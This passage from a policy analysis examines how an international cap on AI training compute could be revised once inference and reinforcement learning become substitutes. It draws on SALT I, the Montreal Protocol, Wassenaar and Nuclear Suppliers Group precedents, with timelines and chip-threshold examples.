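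A later rule could redirect much of this equipment. Nvidia's general-purpose chips can both train and run models, so their owners could use them for whatever work the rule still allowed. Chips built only for inference have fewer other uses. Early in 2026, Mint's *Nvidia plans new chip to speed AI processing, shake up computing market* reported that Nvidia was designing an inference system with technology it had agreed to license from the startup Groq in a $20 billion deal. OpenAI had announced a large purchase of "dedicated inference capacity" from Nvidia. Companies that own more inference-only equipment are likely to demand a longer transition.

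Revenue grew even faster. Anthropic took in $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Its customers pay for inference, although the published figures don't separate reasoning from other use. Anthropic directly employed only about 5,300 people in September 2026, but Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) also counts more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. Many of these customers would have their own reasons to oppose a limit. Anthropic would too, as a user of its own model. It reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September.

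Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About half is due before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to cover such commitments. Governments could still limit how much inference Anthropic sells, but they might have to choose between compensating the company and letting it break its contracts.

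There is less evidence on states' relative position. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A limit on commercial inference would therefore cost American companies more, while a limit on reinforcement learning might do more to hinder Chinese developers trying to catch up, as DeepSeek did with R1. Either side could refuse a revision it expected to weaken its position. No available figure shows how much of a country's standing in AI depends on compute that a pretraining cap would not cover.

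No international inspectorate for AI compute exists yet, so the only evidence of how inspection becomes tied to an old category comes from domestic law. The EU and California both wrote training compute into their rules. Ord notes that EU officials can also designate a model by its capabilities, while California's law doesn't allow this. An inspectorate could be retrained and given new powers, so this is probably the easiest form of entrenchment to undo. The practical difficulty is the number of places to inspect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so most of it was with other companies that could run inference.

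The 2024 shift became hard to reverse at different times for different rules. In late 2026 a limit on future reinforcement-learning runs could still have worked, because companies could have kept selling the models they already had. A limit on inference for customers was much harder by then. A reasonable estimate is that it became that hard 19 to 26 months after o1-preview, between the end of March 2026, when Anthropic had just earned more in one quarter than in all of 2025, and early November, when the company disclosed the $895.4 billion in commitments. This estimate is a judgement based largely on one company's accounts, and Anthropic must have signed some of those contracts before it disclosed them.

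### Missile launchers and warheads after 1972

The first nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar gap. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it entered into force on 3 October for five years. It froze the number of fixed launchers for long-range land-based missiles and limited launchers on submarines, but it did not limit warheads. Either side could replace a single-warhead missile with one that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, without changing its launcher count.

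The United States had already begun deploying missiles with multiple warheads. It first flight-tested them in August 1968. It put the land-based Minuteman III, with three warheads, into service in 1970, and the submarine-launched Poseidon, which usually carried about ten, in 1971. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a missile of this kind. According to US Defense Department figures for mid-1972, which include weapons on bombers, the United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,500.

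Negotiators had seen the problem, and in April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying multiple warheads, with on-site inspections. That would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing a weapon the United States had already developed. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that still allowed tests, which would have let it catch up. They agreed on neither proposal, and the Soviet Union began flight tests in 1973 and deployed the warheads soon afterwards.

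The 1990 figures come from data the two governments exchanged for START I, their next major treaty. The 1972 figures combine the US count of land-based launchers with the submarine launchers that the agreement's protocol used as its baseline, and they include Soviet launchers still under construction.

| | Missile launchers, 1972 | Deployed missiles, 1990 | Warheads attributed to them, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
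| United States | 1,710 | 1,672 | 8,210 |
| Soviet Union | 2,358 | 2,338 | 9,416 |

The number of missiles barely changed in 18 years, but by 1990 the average American missile carried almost five warheads and the average Soviet one four. SALT II, signed in June 1979, would have limited the number of missiles with multiple warheads and the number of warheads on each type, but it never entered into force. START I, signed on 31 July 1991, was the first treaty in force to limit the total number of warheads. It took effect on 5 December 1994, more than 26 years after the first American test of a missile with multiple warheads, and gave each side seven years to cut its warheads to 6,000 under the treaty's counting rules.

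SALT I shows how hard it is to add an activity to an agreement once one party has a lead in it and the other is determined to catch up. The treaty did not cause the move to multiple warheads, since the American programme began before the talks. Chips that manufacturers redesigned to fit export limits are a clearer case of a rule prompting a shift.

Inspection was part of the difficulty, because satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. START I dealt with this by assigning a number of warheads to each type of missile and letting inspectors check on site. A compute treaty would face a similar problem if its inspectors could find large data centres but could not tell how much of their work was inference. The main difference is that states could remove warheads from missiles once they agreed to, but they can't remove model weights from everyone who has already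 downloaded them.

### Bounded substitution or compounding gains

If the deployment route is the main danger, states may have time for a slow revision. Inference would loosen the cap by a limited amount, perhaps one to three orders of magnitude, and by more on tasks whose results are easy to check. Developers would still need more pretraining to go beyond that, so the cap would still constrain them somewhat. States could set a lower cap at the start to allow for the expected gain. Ruiloba Portilla takes roughly this view and thinks training thresholds remain useful, as long as someone tracks the exchange rate between training and inference compute.

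The data-generation route could make the same delay much more harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer uses a hundred times the usual inference to improve a model's answers. By Ord's rule, this adds 1.4 effective orders of magnitude. If training a new model on those answers preserves half the gain, the developer ends the first round 0.7 orders ahead and can then repeat the process. Five equal rounds add 3.5 orders of magnitude without any more pretraining. But if each round adds only half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 1.4. Whether a slow revision is good enough depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink from one round to the next, and there are no public measurements of this for language models.

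Arguments about reinforcement learning don't settle the matter either. Ord expects that it will soon become too expensive to scale. Epoch AI doubts the estimate behind this prediction because it comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and because training methods have probably improved since o3.

The evidence for a limit is better than the evidence for compounding, but it covers only the deployment route. A useful check would be to compare successive models that had the same amount of pretraining and answer without extra reasoning. If their scores keep rising quickly, developers may be training the benefits of inference into the models. Epoch AI reports that models are rapidly getting better at reasoning without writing out intermediate steps, though it doesn't attribute this to reinforcement learning and notes that larger models may be part of the reason. An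 inspector would need the developer's records of where its training data came from to tell these explanations apart, but a cap on pretraining alone wouldn't require the developer to keep them.

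## The Montreal Protocol: quick adjustments, slow amendments

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light. It began in 1987 with limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Its parties have since tightened those limits by adjustment and added other chemicals by amendment. In the cases dated below, adjustments took effect eight to ten months after the parties adopted them, with one planned exception. Amendments took 19 to 27 months to enter into force, and some large producers joined them more than ten years after adoption.

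### How an adjustment becomes binding

The process starts with Article 6, which requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer, another the environmental effects, and a third the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals.

Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires the parties to base adjustments on these assessments. The parties don't have to wait for the next four-year report, and they adopted adjustments in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997 and 1999. An AI treaty would need at least that freedom, since most leading developers adopted reasoning models within six months.

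The treaty's secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote, and the proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special treatment under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties.

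Suppose 60 developing and 40 developed countries vote. A proposal needs at least 67 votes, including 31 from the first group and 21 from the second. If all 60 developing countries and 7 developed ones support it, it gets 67 votes but fails because it is 14 short of the 21 developed-country votes it needs.

The original rule gave the biggest users more weight by requiring a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* shows that the parties replaced the consumption requirement with the double majority three years later. An AI treaty could likewise weight votes by compute, which would give the United States and perhaps China a veto, or require separate majorities from different groups of states.

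After the decision, the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary (the official who keeps its records), notifies all parties. The adjustment takes effect six months after that notice, unless the decision sets another date, and binds every party, even one that voted against it.

The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) gives the dates for one set of adjustments. The parties adopted them in Vienna on 7 December 1995, the Secretary-General sent the notice on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes entered into force on 5 August, about eight months after adoption. Since the proposals had to circulate six months before the meeting, the procedure took at least 14 months. Two of those months passed between adoption and the notice, which should be sent "forthwith" under Article 2(9).

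Other rounds took slightly longer. The parties adopted the next adjustments on 17 September 1997, and these entered into force on 5 June 1998, almost nine months later. The heading on the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) adds "not in force for the United States", which is hard to reconcile with Article 2(9). It may refer to an amendment in the same document that the United States had not yet ratified. The adjustments of November 1992 took ten months, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

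In September 2007 the parties used this procedure to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to the ozone layer. Under the 1995 schedule, developing countries would have frozen their use of HCFCs in 2016 and ended it in 2040. The 2007 adjustment moved the freeze to 2013 and the end of most use to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040.

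An adjustment can be in force for years before it restricts anyone. The 2007 decision gave developing countries more than five years before their freeze, so factories had time to change their equipment. That delay would be too long for a compute cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the low estimate given earlier, a fixed cap would become 243 times looser in five years.

### What an adjustment can change

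An adjustment can change the limits on a listed chemical and the dates when they apply. It can also change the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, a number that compares the damage it does to the ozone layer with the damage done by the same mass of a standard CFC. Parties multiply the quantity of each chemical by this number to calculate how much counts towards a limit. In 1995 they lowered the number for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, so 1,000 tonnes counted as 600 instead of 700.

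A compute treaty could use a similar weight to convert inference into an equivalent amount of pretraining. Parties could then adjust the weight as the exchange rate between the two changed, but only if the treaty already counted inference.

The parties can't add a chemical by adjustment. Article 2(9) lets them decide the "scope, amount and timing" of further reductions, but only for "controlled substances", which the treaty defines as those listed in its annexes.

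### Adding a chemical takes an amendment

Under the current Article 2(10), the parties can add substances to an annex and decide what controls apply to them, but only through the amendment procedure of the Vienna Convention, the 1985 treaty under which they negotiated the Protocol. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 9* sets out that procedure, which begins much like an adjustment. The secretariat circulates the text six months in advance, and if the parties can't reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote, without the separate majorities an adjustment requires.

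Unlike an adjustment, an amendment must be ratified after it is adopted. By default, it enters into force 90 days after two-thirds of the Protocol's parties have ratified it. An amendment can set a lower threshold, and the Montreal and Kigali amendments required only 20 ratifications. A state that ratifies after an amendment has entered into force is bound 90 days after its own ratification.

The table gives the dates for all five amendments. Ratification dates come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010) and its *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025).

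| Amendment | Main addition | Adopted | In force | United States | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | More CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | Dec 1991 | Dec 1991 | June 1991 | June 1992 |
| Copenhagen | HCFCs, methyl bromide | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | March 1994 | Nov 1995 | April 2003 | March 2003 |
| Montreal | Licences for trade in listed chemicals | 17 September 1997 | 10 November 1999 | Oct 2003 | Nov 2000 | May 2010 | March 2003 |
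| Beijing | Bromochloromethane, limits on HCFC production | 3 December 1999 | 25 February 2002 | Oct 2003 | March 2002 | May 2010 | March 2003 |
| Kigali | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | Oct 2022 | Sept 2018 | June 2021 | Sept 2021 |

The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at their 1997 meeting, so the two can be compared. The adjustments were in force for all parties by June 1998. The amendment entered into force 17 months later, and by then neither the United States nor China had ratified it. China ratified it in May 2010, almost 13 years after the meeting. Similarly, Russia took 13 years to accept the Copenhagen Amendment.

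Entry into force can therefore be a misleading measure of success. When the Kigali Amendment took effect, 65 parties had ratified it, including the EU and Japan but not the United States, China, India or Russia. The low threshold still let willing parties start sooner. Two-thirds of the parties had ratified by 23 May 2022, so under the default rule the amendment would have entered into force that August, more than three and a half years later than it did.

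Part of the delay comes from the order in which states must ratify. According to a document on the Ozone Secretariat's website, a party can't ratify a later amendment unless it has already ratified the earlier ones or ratifies them at the same time. China accepted the Montreal and Beijing amendments on the same day, and Russia accepted three amendments together in December 2005. A government that objects to one amendment can therefore end up outside the next one as well.

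This also limits what adjustments can achieve. A state that has not ratified the amendment controlling a chemical has no limit on that chemical for an adjustment to tighten, so an adjustment binds every party only if all of them have already accepted the underlying control.

### The parties' attempts to speed up amendments

The 1987 text was less clear about how to add a chemical. It referred to the Vienna Convention's procedure, but it also had a line under which a decision took effect once two-thirds of the parties present and voting had accepted it. That line could have supported an argument for adding chemicals without ratification. The parties deleted it in the London Amendment. At the meeting that adopted the amendment, they also asked the parties to the Vienna Convention to look for ways to speed up amendments, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/16*.

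In 2004 the European Community proposed a faster route. The Ozone Secretariat's *Proposal for Expedited Amendment of the Montreal Protocol* describes a new Article 2(10 bis) under which the parties could add new controlled substances. According to a summary on EU Monitor, a state could opt out until it was able to comply, an approach related to the tacit acceptance procedures of other treaties. The Protocol's current text contains no such article.

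In a document on the Ozone Secretariat's site, the Community argued that the process of adding chemicals was "extremely long and unwieldy" and that it often took more than 12 years for 80% of parties to ratify. The ratification counts suggest that this was somewhat exaggerated. The Copenhagen Amendment had 164 of 188 parties, or 87%, by its twelfth anniversary, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification/accession/acceptance/approval of the agreements* (2004). The Beijing Amendment reached 84% in just under 11 years. Still, even with such wide support, the Protocol did not gain a quick way to add chemicals, although some parties had wanted one since 1990.

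### HFCs as a case of substitution

HFCs are the closest parallel in the Protocol's history to the move away from pretraining. They contain no chlorine, so they don't deplete the ozone layer the way CFCs and HCFCs do, and they work well in refrigerators and air conditioners. From the early 1990s, manufacturers switched to them as limits on the older chemicals tightened. The switch was lawful and helped the parties meet their targets. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, many more than a thousand times as strong as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

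Governments noticed the problem long before they acted on it under the Montreal Protocol. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, listed HFCs among its greenhouse gases. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, and the United States, Canada and Mexico made a joint proposal later that year.

India, China and Brazil were among the early opponents of an HFC amendment, and Gulf states later resisted it too. Some argued that a treaty on ozone should not regulate gases that don't harm ozone, and that HFCs belonged in the climate negotiations. Others worried about the cost of replacements, patents on them, and how well they would work in very hot countries. President Obama and President Xi agreed in June 2013 to cooperate on reducing HFCs, but the parties took three more years to adopt an amendment. By 2016 they had four competing proposals from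 41 parties, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016).

The compromise gave countries different deadlines. ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, an entry in an environmental law database, says that developed countries would begin to cut HFCs by 2019, most developing countries would freeze their use in 2024, and some would wait until 2028. By the late 2040s, all countries would use no more than 15–20% of their baselines. Money from the Protocol's fund for developing countries and an exemption for certain equipment in very hot countries also made the deal easier to accept.

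HFC use kept growing during the talks. Estimates of the growth rate from the period vary, but many are around 10% a year. At that rate, use would have almost doubled in the seven years between the first proposals and the agreement.

The agreement also rewarded some of the later growth. China's limits depend partly on how much HFC it produced and used in 2020–2022, according to Climate Cooperation China. Each additional tonne in those years raised the baseline from which later cuts would start. A compute treaty that based each country's inference limit on its recent use would create a similar incentive to increase use, and developers can add inference much faster than chemical companies can build factories. Basing the limits on use before the talks began would avoid this, although states that started late would object.

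China's national rules followed fairly quickly after it ratified the amendment. It accepted the amendment on 17 June 2021, and UNEP's *China implements HFC import and export licensing system* (2021) reports that it began licensing HFC imports and exports on 1 November. In December 2020, the US Congress passed a law to phase down HFCs, almost two years before the United States ratified the amendment.

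Developed countries faced their first HFC limits about ten years after the first proposals, and China about fifteen years after. Governments already knew that HFCs warmed the climate, and manufacturers had begun to develop alternatives, so the slow part was deciding to act.

### Why the ozone treaty worked, and what AI lacks

Substitutes made it easier for companies to accept limits on CFCs. A refrigerator needs a fluid that carries heat, and it works about as well with one that doesn't harm the ozone layer. When HFCs created a second problem, manufacturers could again develop substitutes.

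A compute treaty would probably not have this advantage. It limits compute to limit capability, which is also what customers pay for. If a developer finds a substitute for pretraining that works equally well, it brings back the danger along with the benefit. Narrow models that do useful work without dangerous general abilities might help in some markets, but they wouldn't replace the general models that companies now sell.

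The London Amendment set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. China joined the Protocol and accepted the London Amendment on the same day in June 1991, and India did the same a year later. The timing suggests that the promise of money helped persuade them to join.

The London Amendment also put pressure on states that stayed out. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the newly listed chemicals from states that had not accepted the controls on them. The Kigali Amendment's equivalent rules for HFCs start only in 2033, so states outside it face less pressure to join for now.

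A fund could help countries that depend on foreign AI services or have few chips. It would do much less to persuade the United States or China, since neither would accept a weaker strategic position in return for a grant. The Multilateral Fund has also spent only a few billion dollars over three decades, less than 1% of Anthropic's spending commitments. Trade restrictions might work better, because AI developers depend on a small number of chip suppliers.

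AI most resembles the ozone case in having few producers. A handful of companies train the leading models, as a small group of chemical companies once made most CFCs, though inference is less concentrated than training. Having few producers makes monitoring easier, but it also makes each large producer's refusal more damaging. NRDC's *China Accepts Kigali Amendment, Will Phase Down HFCs* calls China the world's largest fluorochemical producer and notes that it was the 122nd country to join the amendment, almost five years after its adoption.

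### Which procedure a compute cap would need

Lowering a pretraining cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP resembles an adjustment. Under the Protocol's rules and at its usual pace, such a change could bind all parties 14 to 16 months after a state proposed it. Extending the cap to reinforcement learning or inference would be like adding a chemical, which requires an amendment. It would enter into force 25 to 33 months after it was proposed, including the six months' notice, and would bind only the states that had ratified it. By the earlier estimate, limiting inference for customers became much harder 19 to 26 months after the release of o1-preview, so even an amendment proposed on the day of the release would probably have come too late.

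The parties' handling of HCFCs suggests a way around this. In 1990 they listed HCFCs as "transitional substances", which states had to report data on but not limit. Article 2(9) allows adjustments only for controlled substances, so the parties needed the Copenhagen Amendment to impose the first limits. They then tightened those limits by adjustment in 1995 and 2007. The 1995 adjustment lowered a figure in the formula for developed countries' cap from 3.1% to 2.8%.

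A treaty that only required developers to report their reinforcement learning and inference compute would be like the Protocol in 1990. It would give states useful data, but they would still need an amendment to impose a cap. If the original treaty also set a limit on each activity, even a very generous one, and allowed adjustments to it, the parties could tighten it later without ratification. Negotiators would have to settle the definitions and measurement rules at the start, when they would know least about how developers would use the extra compute.

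## Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group: lists revised by consensus

Some groups of states avoid the wait for ratification by making political promises instead of treaties. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers equipment, materials and technology for nuclear programmes. Members of both agree on lists of sensitive items, and each government promises to require a licence before a company exports them.

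In *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau describe Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and two similar bodies as informal groups of participating states. A new list entry needs no ratification, but it binds companies only once their own government has written it into national law.

A single government can also stop a change to the common lists, because members take all decisions by consensus, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by an American non-profit, claims that members have no veto over revisions, unlike members of CoCom, the Western export-control body that Wassenaar replaced. That is true only of a state's own controls, which it can tighten without asking anyone.

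Wassenaar has 42 members, including the United States and Russia but not China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group includes all three, so its membership is closer to what a compute agreement would need.

### One year of the Wassenaar cycle

A government that wants to change a Wassenaar list usually submits its proposal in early March, according to *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014). The form has 13 sections, including the current wording, the proposed wording and a technical justification. To add a dual-use item, the government has to argue that it matters to military capabilities, that buyers can't easily get it from non-members, and that export controls on it could work. In a 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, for example, the proposing government argued that they were light and efficient enough for a portable weapon that dazzles people.

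Experts from the member states meet for two weeks in June. They consider about 60 proposals in an average year and form working groups on the difficult ones. Governments negotiate over the summer, and the experts meet again in the autumn. They send agreed wording to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members, usually in December. If a government still objects, the members either drop the proposal or carry it over. By an unwritten rule, they can discuss it for three years before its sponsor must withdraw and rewrite it.

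Adoption therefore takes about nine months from the March deadline. Writing the changes into national law can add almost a year, because many governments have to translate the new text or fit it into a list with a different structure. Evans notes that a few countries use the Wassenaar lists as they stand, so changes apply there at once. Members of a compute agreement could do the same by passing laws that refer to the current version of its rules, though some parliaments would object to giving up control over later changes.

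The United States published its rule for the December 2022 decisions on 18 October 2023, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The EU's version of the December 2025 decisions took effect on 20 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Each date came about 20 months after early March of the year in which members discussed the proposals.

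That is between the 14 to 16 months for a Montreal adjustment and the 25 to 33 months for an amendment. Wassenaar members use the same procedure to add an item as to change a number, so changing what the list covers takes no extra legal step. But a government that notices a problem in April has to wait 11 months for the next deadline.

The cycle also depends on members being able to meet. They cancelled all 2020 meetings because of the pandemic, and the 2019 lists stayed in force. Members agreed on updates again in 2021, although the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes the 2022 plenary as the first since 2019. Members can evidently revise the lists without a full meeting, and a compute agreement could allow this from the start.

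Wassenaar's one tool for urgent cases is the validity note, which makes an entry expire on a set date unless members renew it. Members can attach one when they know that a text must change immediately but haven't had time to study the effects. Three such notes were active in 2012. They make it easier to accept an imperfect rule for a short time, but every member still has to agree to the rule.

### Computers as an early warning

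Export controls on computers are the closest precedent for a limit on computing power. In 1954 CoCom's list covered electronic computers other than office calculating machines. As ordinary businesses began to buy computers, CoCom's members tried to single out the most powerful ones. They changed their definition of these machines repeatedly in the 1980s because new designs kept falling outside it.

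CoCom eventually settled on "composite theoretical performance", a measure of how many operations a machine could in theory perform each second. According to Evans, CoCom had invented this measure for the list and no company used it, so manufacturers had to run extra tests to find out whether they needed a licence.

Wassenaar inherited the measure in the 1990s, when a change took around two years to get from proposal to national law. Computer performance was likely to double in that time, so members had to guess where the market would be when a limit took effect. To use invented figures, if ordinary office computers scored 500 when a government proposed a limit of 800, they might score 1,000 by the time it applied, and exporters would need licences for machines that anyone could buy in a shop. A limit of 2,000 would avoid this but might exempt machines with real military value.

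Updating the limit stopped helping once buyers could build a supercomputer by linking machines that were each below it. Members kept a rule for large single purchases and turned to the software that connects the machines. Linking smaller machines was a form of arbitrage, like the shift from pretraining to inference. A cap on inference would have the same weakness if it applied to each data centre separately.

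### Intrusion software and the eight-year delay

Wassenaar members agreed at their plenary of 3–4 December 2013 to control surveillance and hacking tools. One group of entries concerned intrusion software, which gets past a device's defences to extract data or change how the device runs. The entries covered the systems used to build, deliver and operate such software, and the technical information needed to develop it. Governments wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to regimes that would use it against journalists and dissidents.

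The EU had applied the new controls by 31 December 2014. The US Commerce Department proposed its own rule on 20 May 2015, more than 17 months after the plenary, and security researchers strongly opposed it. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often write code that exploits it and send that code to the manufacturer as proof. The manufacturer and the colleagues who help test a fix may be in other countries. Researchers argued that the rule would require a licence for much of this work and leave flaws unfixed for longer.

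By March 2016 the US government had accepted that it would have to renegotiate the 2013 text, according to NTI. The 2016 plenary solved only part of the problem. In December 2017 members exempted information shared to report flaws or respond to attacks. The United States did not publish its rule until October 2021, and the rule took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the 2013 decision.

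The renegotiation accounts for about half of that delay. The other half came after the United States had obtained the exemptions it wanted, so it is hard to attribute to the need for consensus. For more than seven years, EU exporters were subject to a control that their American competitors did not face, although both sides had agreed to it on the same day.

Wassenaar members keep their discussions confidential, so most researchers probably saw the wording only when it was final. Negotiators of a compute agreement could easily make a similar mistake. For example, a limit on inference might restrict the long automated tests that developers use to look for dangerous behaviour. Publishing a draft before adoption would add a few months, but the intrusion-software case suggests that it could save years.

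### Russian objections since 2022

Russia has blocked new controls at Wassenaar since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Because the talks are confidential, the evidence comes from outside observers or participating governments. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by a Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the control lists. A European Commission white paper of January 2024 also cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies.

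Helder (2025), in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, claims that Russia has consistently vetoed additions. That seems too strong, because NTI lists new controls in 2022 on technology for supersonic flight and submarine propulsion, and in 2023 on high-performance electronics. But quantum computers still had no agreed entry after the December 2024 plenary.

Members have continued to refine existing entries. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that at the plenary of 3–4 December, members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among others. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems that no longer had military significance.

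Many of the recent changes loosened the rules. National Law Review reports that the limit for one common type of industrial laser rose from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and the limit for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. The number of yearly updates is a misleading measure of how well Wassenaar keeps up with technology, because members can raise the limit on a familiar laser every year and still fail to cover a new kind of computer.

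The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026. No public account of its outcome had appeared by 4 December.

A comparison with the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials, suggests that membership matters as much as the voting rule. Its members also decide by consensus, but they don't include Russia. They recently tightened the group's control on machines that build DNA and RNA automatically, which now covers those that can make chains longer than 500 bases (the units of genetic code), down from 1,500.

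### How willing states went ahead

Governments that wanted the blocked controls began to adopt them on their own. Helder reports that the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom did so in the two years before September 2025. New Zealand followed on 30 October 2025 with national controls on electronics, computers and materials processing, according to a newsletter from the University of Liège (2025).

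The European Commission can update the EU's common list without a new law, but only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in international regimes or treaties. If Russia blocked an entry at Wassenaar, there was no regime decision to reflect, so the Commission could not use this power to add the item. In its 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed that member states, as Wassenaar members, each accept a commitment to control the blocked items, which it would then add to the EU list.

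The member states made such commitments on 23 May 2025. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September, and it came into force on 15 November after a period in which the European Parliament and the Council could object. The list had a new group of EU-only entries, which included quantum computers and very powerful chips. On 15 April 2026 the member states notified the Commission of further commitments. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted the resulting update on 14 September. That update came into force on 20 November.

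Each update also included changes that the regimes had agreed by consensus, so the two routes can be compared.

| Items on the EU list | Agreed | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar decisions of 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 15 November 2025 | 11 |
| EU members' first extra commitments | 23 May 2025 | 15 November 2025 | 6 |
| Wassenaar decisions of 2025 | 4 December 2025 | 20 November 2026 | 11½ |
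| EU members' further commitments | By 15 April 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 7 |

The extra commitments became law four to five months faster, mainly because less time passed between member states making them and the EU's yearly update. The table leaves out the time before anyone agreed. Almost 22 months passed between the white paper and the first EU-only entries, and Russia had been blocking proposals before that. The second round was much easier because the method already existed.

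Some of the new entries apply directly to AI hardware. The 2025 list covers chips with a "total processing performance", a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. The 2026 update adds data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if they pack enough performance into a small area:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The limit is a density of 5.92. A data-centre chip that scores 4,000 with an area of 600 square millimetres has a density of 6.67, so its exporter needs a licence. If the same chip had an area of 700 square millimetres, its density would be 5.71 and this entry would not apply. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the entry by making the chip larger, although that would usually cost more.

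The EU also reversed part of an earlier decision. Its 2026 list still includes quantum computers, but the entry for computer technology no longer covers the know-how for developing, producing or using them. A small group can correct a rule within a year when it doesn't need the consent of the state that originally opposed the rule.

Other countries may be copying these entries. On 1 September 2026 South Korea added about 80 list updates to its rules, including advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) by the law firm Yulchon. Yulchon attributes the updates to the international regimes. But similar entries in the EU came from commitments outside the consensus, so South Korea may have adopted some of those too.

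### Nuclear suppliers and the causes of delay

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires international inspections when a state exports equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material. The treaty doesn't define which equipment this covers. Fifteen states began meeting informally in Vienna in 1971 to work out a definition, with the Swiss professor Claude Zangger as chair. In 1974 this group, now called the Zangger Committee, adopted a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers inspections.

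India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The test persuaded the main suppliers that existing controls were too weak, and they began meeting in London, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The group included France, which was not on the Zangger Committee because it had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The suppliers agreed on their first guidelines in 1977 and published them in 1978. Unlike the Zangger list, the guidelines also covered the technology for building and using the listed equipment.

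Neither list covered dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, that can help make a bomb but also have ordinary industrial uses. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought many such goods for a secret weapons programme. The NSG had not held a full meeting for more than a decade, but its members met in The Hague in March 1991 and agreed on a dual-use list in Warsaw in April 1992.

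They could work that quickly partly because they had earlier controls to build on. CoCom had controlled nuclear items since at least 1954, and Evans describes the NSG's dual-use list as having moved over from CoCom. The missing element had been a shared belief that the controls were necessary. Negotiators of a compute agreement could prepare similarly by defining and measuring inference before there is enough support to limit it.

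Rules on enrichment and reprocessing took much longer. Enrichment makes uranium usable in reactors or, if taken further, in bombs. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Suppliers had listed equipment for both since the 1970s, but their guidelines asked only for restraint in selling it. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell it to any state that did not already have a working plant. Members could not agree on who should be allowed to buy, and countries that might want their own plants objected to permanently dividing states into those with the technology and those without.

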